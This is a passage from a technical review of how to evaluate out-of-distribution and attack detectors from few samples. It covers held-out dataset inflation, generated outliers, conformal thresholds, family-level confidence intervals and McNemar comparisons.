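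On CIFAR-100, the usual test picks the wrong detector. The detector that learns a weight for every feature scores almost 14 points higher than the one that learns nothing on that test, but 6 points lower on a new dataset. On ImageNet, it is still the best of the four on new data, but its advantage shrinks from 9.8 points to 2.5.

Lee and Kang attribute most of the inflation to information about which known classes an image resembles. For example, if images from one OOD dataset tend to look like bottles to the classifier, a detector can learn to flag anything that looks like a bottle. This works on the rest of that dataset but not on a dataset whose images look like trees.

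To test the explanation, they gave a detector each image's distances to all the known classes, either in class order or sorted from smallest to largest. Sorting hides which class each distance belongs to. With sorting, the inflation fell from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100.

They also derive a formula for detectors that use a weighted sum of their inputs:

inflation = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

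Here Δ is the vector from the average ID input to the average input from the test dataset, with distances scaled by how much the inputs normally vary. θ is the angle between Δ and the corresponding vector for the other OOD datasets. The formula gives the inflation in d′, a measure of separation equal to √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function. If every OOD dataset lies in the same direction from the ID data, θ is zero and there is no inflation.

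The 13 summary measures don't show which class an image resembles. On ImageNet, their average vector had a length of 1.61 and a cosine of 0.891, which gives an inflation of about 0.18. For 13 random combinations of the network's features, the length was only 0.55, but the cosine was 0.403, so the inflation was about 0.33. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflations over 274 combinations of classifier and input.

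More images from the same dataset wouldn't remove this gap, because the formula describes detectors fitted on unlimited data. But the inflation fell each time Lee and Kang added another OOD dataset to the fit, and it had not levelled off by the last one.

The results don't apply to detectors that learn nothing from OOD data. Choosing one constant on a designated validation dataset also seems safe, but choosing it on the dataset used for the test, as Liang and colleagues did with ODIN's two settings, inflated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Some of the larger gaps may also come from specialisation, because the usual test uses a separate detector fitted to each OOD dataset, while the held-out version uses one detector fitted to several.

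### Different data, different winners

Rankings also change between datasets for detectors that learn nothing from OOD data. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared four detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and none beat all the others on every pair. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only three with a tenth of the ID training data. The experiment didn't shrink the OOD test set, so it doesn't show that a small one changes the ranking.

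De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found the same inconsistency in detectors built on CLIP. They tested seven detectors with 17 ID datasets, and each had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. They then compared CLIP with two similar models and estimated the probability that each apparent winner was the real one. It was above 95% in 33 of 39 cases, so sampling noise can't explain most of the changes in ranking.

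On photographs of birds, MaxLogit missed about 2% of OOD images and MCM missed 23%. On ImageNet, MCM did better, missing 60% while MaxLogit missed 73%. One proposed explanation is that the detectors use different evidence. MaxLogit measures how well an image matches its best class, while MCM measures how much better that match is than the image's matches to other classes.

### The case for a large test set

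In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) argue that many OOD datasets are too small, which limits the statistical strength of results. They also say that in common datasets for telling similar classes apart, the OOD images are either very close to the ID data or very far from it. Their dataset has 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of object, mostly food, taken with a prototype industrial sorting machine.

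The OOD images are sorted by difficulty. When the task is to recognise types of wheat, for instance, the near group contains other foods and the far group contains objects such as glass and stones. The extreme group contains ordinary photographs from other datasets, and a synthetic group imitates faults such as corrupted data. The table shows average miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate for three of the 22 detectors.

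| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| ODIN | 47.7% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| ATS | 66.3% | 48.9% | 0.8% | 13.1% |

A benchmark with only the extreme images would make GRAM look perfect and rank ATS far above ODIN. On the foods and other objects that a sorting machine is more likely to encounter, ODIN is better than ATS, and GRAM misses many inputs. The range of difficulty matters more here than the number of images, but covering all four groups is harder with a small dataset.

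The large number of images does make results for individual classes precise. The near and far groups have 500 images per class, so the standard error of a class's miss rate is at most 2.2 percentage points. In the almond task, GRAM missed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, and sampling noise can't explain miss rates that high.

Krumpl and colleagues also want researchers to report FPR99, the miss rate when the detector accepts 99% of ID inputs, because a factory usually can't afford to reject 5% of its good product. They say measuring FPR99 requires a large test set and that theirs is the first with enough images. FPR99 does require many images, but much of that requirement is for the ID images used to set the threshold.

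The paper's claim to be first is harder to accept. Its almond task has about 2,700 ID test images, 1% of which is 27, while OpenOOD v1.5 has 45,000 ID test images for ImageNet-1K.

ICONIC-444 has 3.1 million images, but its results can't establish how detectors rank in other settings. Detectors that use a network's features did best on ICONIC-444, while methods that adjust the network's internal activations do better on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues therefore present their dataset as an addition to existing benchmarks, not a replacement.

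### More samples or more kinds?

The formula for the effective sample size also shows what a tester gains from each new sample. For n inputs from g equally common kinds, the variance of a measured miss rate has two parts:

variance = p(1 − p) × [ρ/g + (1 − ρ)/n]

Collecting more inputs of the same kinds reduces only the second part. Suppose a tester has 40 attacks from four families, the true miss rate is 20% and the correlation within a family is 0.1. The standard error is then 8.7 points. Adding 40 attacks from the same families would lower it to 7.6 points, but using 40 attacks in total, spread over 20 families, would lower it to 6.6 points.

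Finding a new family of attacks usually takes more effort than collecting another attack from a known one. If it takes c times as much effort, the most efficient number of attacks per family is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a detector's results on attacks from the same family. With c = 25, this is 15 attacks when ρ is 0.1 and five when ρ is 0.5. Even if a tester doesn't know ρ, collecting many attacks per family is wasteful when the detector tends to catch or miss a whole family together.

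Adding more samples of one kind is more useful than adding new kinds when the tester already knows which kind of OOD input matters. A factory testing a detector for glass in almonds needs many pictures of glass and would gain little from pictures of house numbers. More samples also help when two detectors perform similarly on the same kind of data, or when the tester wants a separate miss rate for each kind.

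When nobody knows what the next OOD input will look like, adding more kinds of OOD data is more useful than adding more samples of the same kind. In the Fi-ImageNet-1k experiment, the choice of OOD dataset mattered far more than which 655 images were drawn, so a tester interested in unfamiliar images in general would have learned more from another dataset than from more of the same images. The same reasoning supports holding out whole attack families in security.

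These calculations assume that the families in the test are a random sample of future ones. An attacker who learns which families a detector catches will switch to others, so the miss rate on future attacks could be higher than estimated from the test, however many families the test included.

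## Can generated or unlabelled data replace missing OOD samples?

New kinds of attack are expensive to collect, so a tester may look for substitutes. One option is to use the unlabelled inputs a deployed detector receives every day, which are free and probably include some OOD samples. Another is to use a generative model to produce thousands of artificial outliers. Unlabelled inputs are useful only if the detector's scores indicate how well it separates ID from OOD data. Generated outliers can replace real ones only if the detector responds to both in the same way.

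### Estimating performance from scores alone

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023) start from the fact that a detector's scores on a mixed test set often form two humps, one for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs. If the humps are far apart, the detector is probably working well.

Their method first splits the unlabelled scores into two groups. The best of their three ways to do this fits a bell curve to the scores of some known ID images, then treats test inputs that fit the curve well as ID and the rest as OOD. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each group and combines them into a distance called Gscore:

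Gscore = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

A linear regression then converts Gscore into a predicted AUROC or FPR95:

predicted performance = θ₁ × Gscore + θ₀

The developer has to find θ₁ and θ₀ from labelled data, where the true performance is known. For this, the team assembled Gbench, a collection of 200 public image datasets from computer-vision research and the data-science competition site Kaggle. It includes photos of butterflies and cracks, satellite images and medical scans. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they fitted the regression on 150 of the datasets and tested it on the other 50.

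The table gives the typical error of the predictions (the root mean squared error) in percentage points, for two detectors.

| Method | FPR95, largest probability | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, largest probability | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume inputs with confidence above 0.9 are ID | 71.9 | 40.3 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| Distance between the features of the datasets | 12.7 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Gscore, groups from k-means clustering | 8.7 | 11.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
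| Gscore, groups from the ID bell curve | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

An error of 3.5 points is impressive for a method that uses no test-set labels, though individual predictions can be further off. In a separate test on six new datasets, the method predicted that ODIN would miss 37.5% of one set of medical images, but ODIN missed 26.8%.

The 50 test datasets also aren't entirely new. Gbench counts LSUN and a shrunken copy of it as two datasets, and it has several collections of flowers and faces. A random split can put one dataset in the regression data and a very similar one in the test data, which probably makes the errors look smaller.

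### What happens with small or unequal test sets?

Zhang and colleagues report that the method still works with only 50 or 100 test images, half of them OOD. Their evidence is that Gscore remains strongly correlated with the detector's performance. They don't give the prediction error in points for sets this small.

They also varied the ratio of ID to OOD images from 1:100 to 100:1. The correlation stayed high between 1:10 and 10:1 but weakened outside that range. When they varied both the ratio and the size of the sets, the correlation was 0.83, compared with more than 0.97 for FPR95 with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. The method then needed about 3,000 known ID images to fit the bell curve, instead of 100.

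A simple calculation helps explain why the ratio matters. If a detector flags a share q of all inputs, then q = πd + (1 − π)f, where π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Solving for d gives:

d = (q − (1 − π)f) / π

A tester can measure the share of inputs flagged (q) without labels and the false-alarm rate (f) on known ID data, but still needs the share of inputs that are OOD (π) to calculate the miss rate. Suppose the detector flags 10% of inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It misses 45% of OOD inputs if they make up 10% of all inputs, but only 4% if they make up 5.5%. Gscore also uses the shape of the score distribution, but its regression still depends on the mix of ID and OOD data it was trained on.

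Knowing π doesn't help much when attacks are rare. In a batch of 10,000 events with five attacks, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 500 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 22. The attacks add at most five flags, so the total number of flags is almost useless for estimating how many attacks the detector caught. If the detector gave all five attacks the same scores as benign events, the batch would look as if it contained no attacks.

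The regression is another obstacle for a security team because it requires many labelled OOD datasets that vary in difficulty. A team that had 150 different families of attack wouldn't be short of OOD samples. The team could fit the regression on photographs instead, but the experiments give no evidence that the same θ₁ and θ₀ would work for network traffic.

### Searching for outliers that a detector misses

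A tester can also generate OOD inputs and search for ones that the detector accepts. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested detectors this way in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of house numbers as one of the OOD sources.

The method requires a generator g that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The first generator rotates, shifts, stretches or skews an existing photograph, and the second changes its colours. The third is StyleGAN2, a neural network that learned to make new house-number images from a large collection of real ones.

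The search begins with a random z and repeatedly proposes a small change. It gives each z a probability proportional to:

exp(−S(g(z))/T)

S is the OOD score and T is a temperature, set to 1 here. Images with low scores therefore have high probability. The search accepts any change that lowers the score and sometimes one that raises it, which helps it escape local minima. After 2,000 steps, it keeps the image with the lowest score. The team ran 5,000 of these searches for each detector and generator.

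They summarise the worst failure with MinRank, the number of ID test images that score lower than the lowest-scoring outlier. In the ten-image example, the lowest-scoring letter scores 0.35 and four digits score below it, so MinRank is 4 out of a possible 6. If a search found a letter that scored 0.15, MinRank would fall to 2.

Six detectors had an AUROC above 0.99 on the original house numbers. The table shows the results after the search. The highest possible MinRank is 10,000.

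| Detector | AUROC, original images | AUROC, rotated or shifted | AUROC, StyleGAN2 | MinRank, original images | MinRank, StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.893 | 8,208 | 6,866 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.620 | 5,636 | 1,774 |
| ROWL | 0.997 | 0.675 | 0.659 | 5,213 | 260 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.616 | 6,203 | 1,522 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.488 | 2,427 | 0 |
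| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.169 | 69 | 2 |

The original AUROCs are all within half a point of each other, but the detectors fail to very different degrees under search. CSI would have to flag 31% of ID images to catch every StyleGAN2 image the search found, and outlier exposure would have to flag 82%. The Mahalanobis detector already had a MinRank of 69 on the original photographs, so it scored at least one ordinary house number as more normal than 99% of the ID images.

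The failures can also suggest what to fix. For example, the Mahalanobis detector confidently accepted pink and cyan images as in-distribution. Detectors built in similar ways often missed the same outliers, but outlier exposure and CSI, which work differently, could each detect the outliers that the other handled worst.

The AUROCs after the search don't estimate performance in ordinary use, because each run keeps only the hardest image it finds. MinRank also depends on how many outliers the tester tries. If each outlier has a 1% chance of ranking among the 100 most normal-looking inputs, the tester has an 18% chance of finding one that does in 20 tries and is almost certain to find one in 1,000. MinRank therefore tends to get worse as the OOD set grows, while the expected miss rate stays the same. A tester who compares two detectors by MinRank has to search equally hard for both.

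Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could pass their test and still miss other kinds of outlier, because a person has to choose the OOD data that the generator imitates. They also found that StyleGAN2 sometimes produced noise instead of realistic house numbers during the search. They kept these images because the noise clearly wasn't ID, so some of the failures involve inputs a detector may never encounter.

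StyleGAN2 would be hard to train on 40 attacks. But rotating or recolouring needs only one original image, and a security team can similarly change an attack's timing, wording or encoding. The team then has to check that the altered attack still works.

### Do detectors treat generated outliers like real ones?

Some of the best recent evidence comes from industrial inspection, because factories also have plenty of normal data and few faults. In *MIMII-Agent*, Purohit, Nishida and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that identifies faulty machines by sound. For each of five machine types, they had 50 recordings of real faults. They made another 50 by giving a language model a description of the machine and having it choose one of ten sound effects, such as squeaking or rattling, to add to a normal sound. They also tried simple hand-written rules and random effects.

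| Machine | AUROC, real faults | AUROC, language model's choice | AUROC, written rules | AUROC, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gearbox | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Bearing | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Slide rail | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Valve | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Testing on faults generated by the language model ranked the machines correctly by difficulty, but the AUROCs were far too high for every machine except the fan. An engineer who saw an AUROC of 0.85 for bearings might rely on a detector that was barely better than guessing on real bearing faults. With random effects, even the ranking was wrong, and the valve appeared to be the easiest machine when it was actually the hardest.

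Purohit and colleagues propose using generated faults only for such relative comparisons. This limit is sensible, but the evidence that generated faults work even for these comparisons is weak. With 50 real faults, each of the lower AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.04, so the true order of the bearing, slide rail and valve is uncertain. Their procedure also adds the effects to machine sounds that another model generated, so the detector may have been reacting partly to that model's artefacts.

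Other studies find that generated outliers can help with comparisons in some settings. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, used an image generator to add objects such as elephants and bathtubs to street scenes, then tested how well 40 models recognised them as unfamiliar. On 656 images hand-picked for realism, the models' FPR95, AUROC and AUPR had correlations of about 0.8 with their results on real unfamiliar objects. The correlations were weaker on the full set of 23,040 generated images.

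Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, chose between ten detectors using anomalies generated by blending pairs of normal images. When the task was to tell one species from all the others, this method picked the best detector for 109 of 200 birds and 62 of 102 flowers. Always choosing the largest model would have been right for 32 birds and 49 flowers. But when the task was to find defects in industrial products, the method picked the best detector for only 2 of 27 products, no better than choosing at random. Blended images of birds look somewhat like other species, but a real defect may be as small as a single bent pin.

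A tester can also use generated outliers to set the threshold. Das, Gangireddy and colleagues (2026), in *FLASH*, used an image generator to make a small set of defects, then pasted them onto photographs of normal products. Thresholds chosen on these images gave an F1 of 78.1% on real defects, compared with 83.6% for thresholds chosen on real defects. This is useful for a factory that has no real defects, but measuring the difference still required them.

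### Whose idea of an outlier?

The main objection to all these tests is that they measure how well a detector handles generated outliers, which may differ from real ones. A model trained on existing images tends to produce variations on them, and a person writing prompts can only ask for attacks that someone has already imagined. *GOOD* (2025), which generates outliers for training, acknowledges that its reliance on a pretrained image generator may limit their variety.

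*Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) measures one such difference on reusable industrial crates. In a network's feature space, the angle between the direction from normal images to generated defects and the direction from normal images to real defects was 73°. This was 50° more than the angle between the directions to two halves of the real defects. A classifier trained with only generated defects had an AUROC of 0.70 on real ones, and adding 10% of the real training defects raised this to 0.88.

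A detector can also do well on generated anomalies because it trained on similar ones. In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), AUPR was usually perfect on validation data that included synthetic anomalies but could be low on unknown real ones.

A generated outlier doesn't have to be typical to expose a failure. If a detector accepts a generated attack and an expert confirms that the attack works, the detector has a weakness, whatever produced the attack. The blank images that Bitterwolf and colleagues made for NINCO are useful for the same reason. But the tester can't infer from 200 such failures how often real attackers will use them, and a generator may find no failures only because it never tried the right kind of attack.

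### Pooling 40 real attacks with 4,000 generated ones

Suppose a security team has 40 real attacks and generates another 4,000. Its detector misses 12 of the real attacks and 200 of the generated ones.

| Attacks in the test | Misses | Miss rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 real | 12 | 30% | 18.1% to 45.4% |
| 4,000 generated | 200 | 5% | 4.4% to 5.7% |
| 4,040 pooled | 212 | 5.2% | 4.6% to 6.0% |

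The pooled result looks much more precise, but its interval doesn't overlap with the interval for real attacks. The expected pooled miss rate is a weighted average:

pooled miss rate = (40 × real miss rate + 4,000 × generated miss rate) / 4,040

Real attacks make up only 1% of the pooled samples, so the pooled miss rate would have been 5.0% if the detector had caught all 40 of them and 5.9% if it had missed them all. The team has precisely measured the detector's performance on a mixture that is 99% generated, which nobody expects to see in deployment.

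Even the narrow interval for the generated attacks may be misleading. If the team made 100 variants of each real attack and the detector's results on variants of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5, the 4,000 variants give an estimate only about as precise as 79 independent attacks would.

Pooling could improve the estimate if the detector missed real and generated attacks at nearly the same rate. If the true miss rate is 30%, an estimate from 40 real attacks has a standard error of 7.2 points, so the pooled estimate would have a smaller typical error if the two rates differed by less than about 7 points. But the team can only check the difference using the same 40 real attacks, so its estimate of the difference also has a standard error of about 7 points. Even if the two measured rates were identical, the true rates could still differ by 14 points.

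## How should a detector be tested on a few dozen OOD samples?

Generated attacks can't stand in for real ones, so a security team with 40 real attacks has to learn as much as it can from those 40. Suppose they come from five families of eight, and the team also has 10,000 benign inputs. A sound test follows this order:

1. Fix the detector, its settings and the method of analysis.
2. Set the threshold on separate benign data, at a false-alarm rate the staff can handle.
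3. Run the detector on the attacks once and count the misses.
4. Calculate an exact interval for the detection rate.
5. Report each attack family separately.
6. Compare rival detectors on the same attacks.
7. Convert the result to precision at several plausible base rates.

The first step keeps the team from making choices that happen to suit these particular attacks. If the team picks the best of ten settings on 40 attacks, it can report a miss rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. The team should also decide in advance what counts as a family, because after seeing six misses it could easily find a grouping that makes them look like an isolated problem.

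### Setting the threshold on benign data

The team doesn't need any attacks to set the threshold. It scores a calibration set of n benign inputs that it didn't use for training, then gives each new input x a conformal p-value:

u(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least S(x)) / (n + 1)

A small u(x) means that few benign inputs look as unusual as x. The detector flags x if u(x) is at most a chosen level α. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain that the false-alarm rate then averages at most α for any detector, as long as new benign inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

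If the team calibrates on 5,000 of its benign inputs with α = 1%, the detector flags anything that scores higher than the 50th-highest calibration score. But the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the team has only one. For a given set, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. This gives the following ranges:

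| Calibration inputs | Target false-alarm rate | Middle 95% of true false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 4.9% to 16.4% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.74% to 1.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.037% |

In the last row, the detector flags only inputs that score higher than all 10,000 calibration inputs, so the threshold depends on a single benign input. A team that can tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000 therefore needs many more benign inputs, no matter how many attacks it has.

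Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the formula on 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images. With a 10% target, the false-alarm rates varied from set to set much as the Beta distribution predicts. Novello et al. also propose cautious versions of AUROC and FPR95 that allow for this variation. These account for chance variation in the ID sample, so they don't make up for a shortage of attacks.

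If the team wants 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 1%, it can use the 39th-highest calibration score as the threshold instead of the 50th. The detector will then catch slightly fewer attacks.

The team should also run the detector on the other 5,000 benign inputs, preferably ones from a later date. With the threshold at the 50th-highest score, the team should expect roughly 30 to 70 false alarms. A count far outside that range would suggest that benign activity has changed since calibration, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. If the detector raises 50 false alarms, the observed rate is 1.0%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.74% to 1.32%.

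### Using several scores without choosing between them

A team that can't decide between several OOD scores might be tempted to pick the one that catches the most of its 40 attacks. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine the scores using only ID data. They calculate a conformal p-value for each of K scores and sort them from smallest to largest. The detector flags the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest p-value is no greater than:

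αi / (K × (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K))

The sum of fractions allows for any dependence between the scores. The constant ε leaves a margin for an unrepresentative calibration set, so the false-alarm rate stays below α with high probability for the team's particular set.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a false-alarm rate of 10%, one standard score detected between 42% and 97% of OOD images on a DenseNet classifier, depending on the OOD dataset. A combination of nine scores detected 95% to 98%. This consistency is useful to a team that can't predict which attack it will face next.

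However, under Magesh and colleagues' condition, the guarantee requires about 25,000 benign calibration inputs for five scores, α = 1%, ε = 1 and 90% confidence. They also point out that no method can guarantee a detection rate without some knowledge of the possible OOD inputs. Although benign data can be used to control false alarms, measuring how many attacks the detector misses requires real attacks.

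### Counting misses, in total and by family

The detector catches 34 of the 40 attacks, a detection rate of 85%. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval is 70% to 94%. A true miss rate anywhere from 6% to 30% is therefore compatible with the result, even if the attacks were independent.

The same total can hide very different results:

| Family | Caught if the misses are spread out | Caught if the misses are in one family |
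|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| B | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| C | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| D | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| E | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Total | 34 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

In the second case, an attacker who uses family E will usually get through. If each attack were equally likely to be missed, the chance of all six misses falling in the same family would be about one in 27,000, so the detector is almost certainly weaker against family E than against the others.

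The rates for single families are still very imprecise. The exact interval for two catches out of eight is 3% to 65%, and for eight out of eight it is 63% to 100%. A detector that caught all eight attacks from family A could therefore still miss more than a third of such attacks. The team should report the counts, because "100%" alone would make the result look far more certain than it is.

### What five families say about a sixth

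The interval of 70% to 94% assumes independent attacks. The team has only five observations for estimating how the detector would do on new families, and the result depends heavily on whether a family like E happened to be among them.

The team can include this uncertainty by bootstrapping over families. They draw five families at random with replacement, keep all eight attacks from each, calculate the detection rate, and repeat this thousands of times. In the second case above, the detection rate is 85% when a draw includes family E once and 70% when it includes E twice. The middle 95% of these rates runs from 55% to 100%.

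The bootstrap works poorly with so few families. About a third of the draws leave out family E and give a detection rate of 100%. Only six different results are possible, and none can account for kinds of family the team hasn't collected. As with the ordinary bootstrap, the interval has zero width if the detector misses no samples.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this weakness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 repositories. Each test used 40 tasks and a bootstrap over repositories to produce a nominal 95% interval.

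| Repositories × tasks from each | Intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 0% |

Five families of eight attacks each fall between the first two rows. The comparison is rough, because choosing repositories at random also shifted the average score by 3 to 4 points. Attack families may well differ more than repositories do. The correlation between tasks from the same repository was about 0.04, while the estimated correlation between attacks from the same family is 0.71, based on the team's results, in which all six misses were in family E. In a test on mathematics problems with a correlation of 0.74, even ten groups of ten gave only 85% coverage.

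Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation ρ from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of samples per group. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few groups. For SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as those from ten.

A security team could estimate ρ by running its detector on a public collection with many attack families. Qiu recommends at least 15 groups for this kind of pilot and warns that ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. An estimate from public attacks is therefore a rough guide to ρ on the team's own data, but it may be better than an estimate from five families.

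### Sharing information between families

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends a Bayesian model for grouped data. In the security example, θ is the average detection rate over all families of this general kind, and d controls how similar the families are. The model has three steps:

- θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and d comes from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution.
- Each family t has its own detection rate θₜ, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).
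- The detector catches each attack in family t with probability θₜ.

Detection rates vary less between families as d increases, and when d is small, the detector tends to catch or miss a whole family together. The team draws many pairs of θ and d at random and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. The middle 95% of the weighted values of θ is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing θ, given the model and its starting assumptions.

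The model also moves each family's estimate towards the average:

expected θₜ = (dθ + attacks caught) / (d + attacks tested)

This formula applies for a given θ and d. Averaging over the weighted pairs raises the estimate for family E from 25% to about 30% and lowers the other four from 100% to about 99%. These changes are small because the counts suggest that the families are very different. If the misses were spread out, each family's estimate would depend more on the other families' counts.

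The table gives 95% intervals for the case where all six misses are in family E. The rows that use ρ are Wilson intervals with the sample size reduced to account for the correlation.

| Method | Interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, assuming 40 independent attacks | 70% to 94% |
| Wilson, correlation of 0.1 within families | 66% to 94% |
| Wilson, correlation of 0.5 within families | 52% to 97% |
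| Bootstrap over families | 55% to 100% |
| Bayesian model with families | about 53% to 98% |

The first interval suits more attacks from the same five families in the same proportions. For new families, the last row is the most defensible because its model allows for unseen kinds of family and doesn't collapse when there are no misses.

In the paper's simulations with 3 to 100 samples, only this model gave intervals with the right coverage for grouped data, partly because the simulated data came from the same model and starting assumptions. With only five families, those assumptions affect the result, so the team should state them and try at least one alternative for d. No model can correct for a collection that contains too many easily noticed attacks.

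### Comparing two detectors

Suppose a second detector, with its threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate, catches 28 of the same 40 attacks. The team should look at the attacks that only one of the detectors caught.

McNemar's test uses only the attacks on which the two detectors disagree. Suppose the first detector catches 34 of 40 attacks and the second catches 28, missing the same six as the first plus six more. All six disagreements favour the first detector. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all six favouring the same one would be 2/2⁶, or about 3%. Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 18%, because it treats the results as coming from separate sets of attacks and so ignores that both detectors missed the same six.

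The table shows how large the difference has to be for McNemar's exact test to give a p-value below 5%.

| Attacks that only the worse detector catches | Attacks that only the better detector must catch | Difference in detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 15 points |
| 1 | 8 | 17.5 points |
| 2 | 10 | 20 points |
| 3 | 12 | 22.5 points |
| 4 | 13 | 22.5 points |

A test on forty attacks therefore can't establish a difference smaller than 15 points at this level, which rules out the differences of one or two points that often decide benchmark rankings. It can also miss larger differences. If the better detector catches everything that the worse one does, the true difference has to be about 19 points for the test to have an 80% chance of finding it. If 25% of attacks are caught only by the better detector and 5% only by the worse one, the true difference is 20 points, but the test finds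 it only about 57% of the time.

The paper on small evaluations recommends a Bayesian comparison that allows for the correlation between two models' results on the same questions. If two detectors catch 34 and 28 of 40 attacks, a simpler version that treats their results as independent gives about a 94% probability that the first has the higher detection rate. This probability is easier to act on than a p-value, but the 40 attacks still provide the same amount of information.

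McNemar's test also assumes that the attacks are independent. If all six disagreements are in one family, the team has learned only that one detector handles that family better. To compare the detectors on new families, the team could count how many families each detector wins. But even if the first detector wins all five, the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 6.25%, so this test can't reach significance at the 5% level with five families. Adding a sixth family would make a significant result possible, but adding 100 attacks from the same five would not.

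### From detection rate to precision

The last step is to calculate precision from the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and several plausible base rates. The last two columns show how precision changes when either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate varies across its exact interval and the other stays at its measured value.

| Base rate | Precision at 85% detection and 1% false alarms | If the detection rate is 70% to 94% | If the false-alarm rate is 0.74% to 1.32% |
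|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 41% to 49% | 39% to 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.8% | 6.6% to 8.6% | 6.1% to 10.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.84% | 0.70% to 0.93% | 0.64% to 1.13% |

The 5,000 benign inputs add more uncertainty to the precision estimate than the 40 attacks do, and the base rate of attacks matters far more than either. A team worried about false alarms should therefore collect more benign data and find out how common attacks are. Collecting more attacks would mainly help it estimate how many the detector will miss.

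### OD-test: tuning and testing on different outliers

This procedure assumes the detector is finished before the test. If the developer still needs OOD data to tune or train it, they also need a way to use that data without spoiling the test.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, propose OD-test, which uses three datasets. The developer trains on ID data, tunes the detector to separate held-out ID data from one set of outliers, and tests it on new ID data and a different set of outliers. The developer then repeats this for every compatible combination of datasets and averages the accuracy, weighting ID and OOD inputs equally.

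An ordinary two-class classifier shows why the third dataset matters. It was almost perfect when its training and test outliers came from the same dataset, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a different outlier dataset, where guessing would give 50%. In general, the two-dataset test inflated results most for the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers.

The main benefit for a team with few attacks is that it can tune the detector on outliers from a public dataset and keep all 40 attacks for the test. The detector may perform worse than if it had been tuned on real attacks, but the test results will reflect any such drop.

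The team could also apply the scheme to its own families, tuning on one and testing on another. Five families give 20 such pairs, but each test has only eight attacks, and the 20 results reuse the same 40 attacks. Averaging the results reduces the effect of an unlucky choice of tuning family, but the data still come from only five families. Shafaei and colleagues' 308 combinations come from seven image datasets and two kinds of noise, so they aren't 308 independent tests either.

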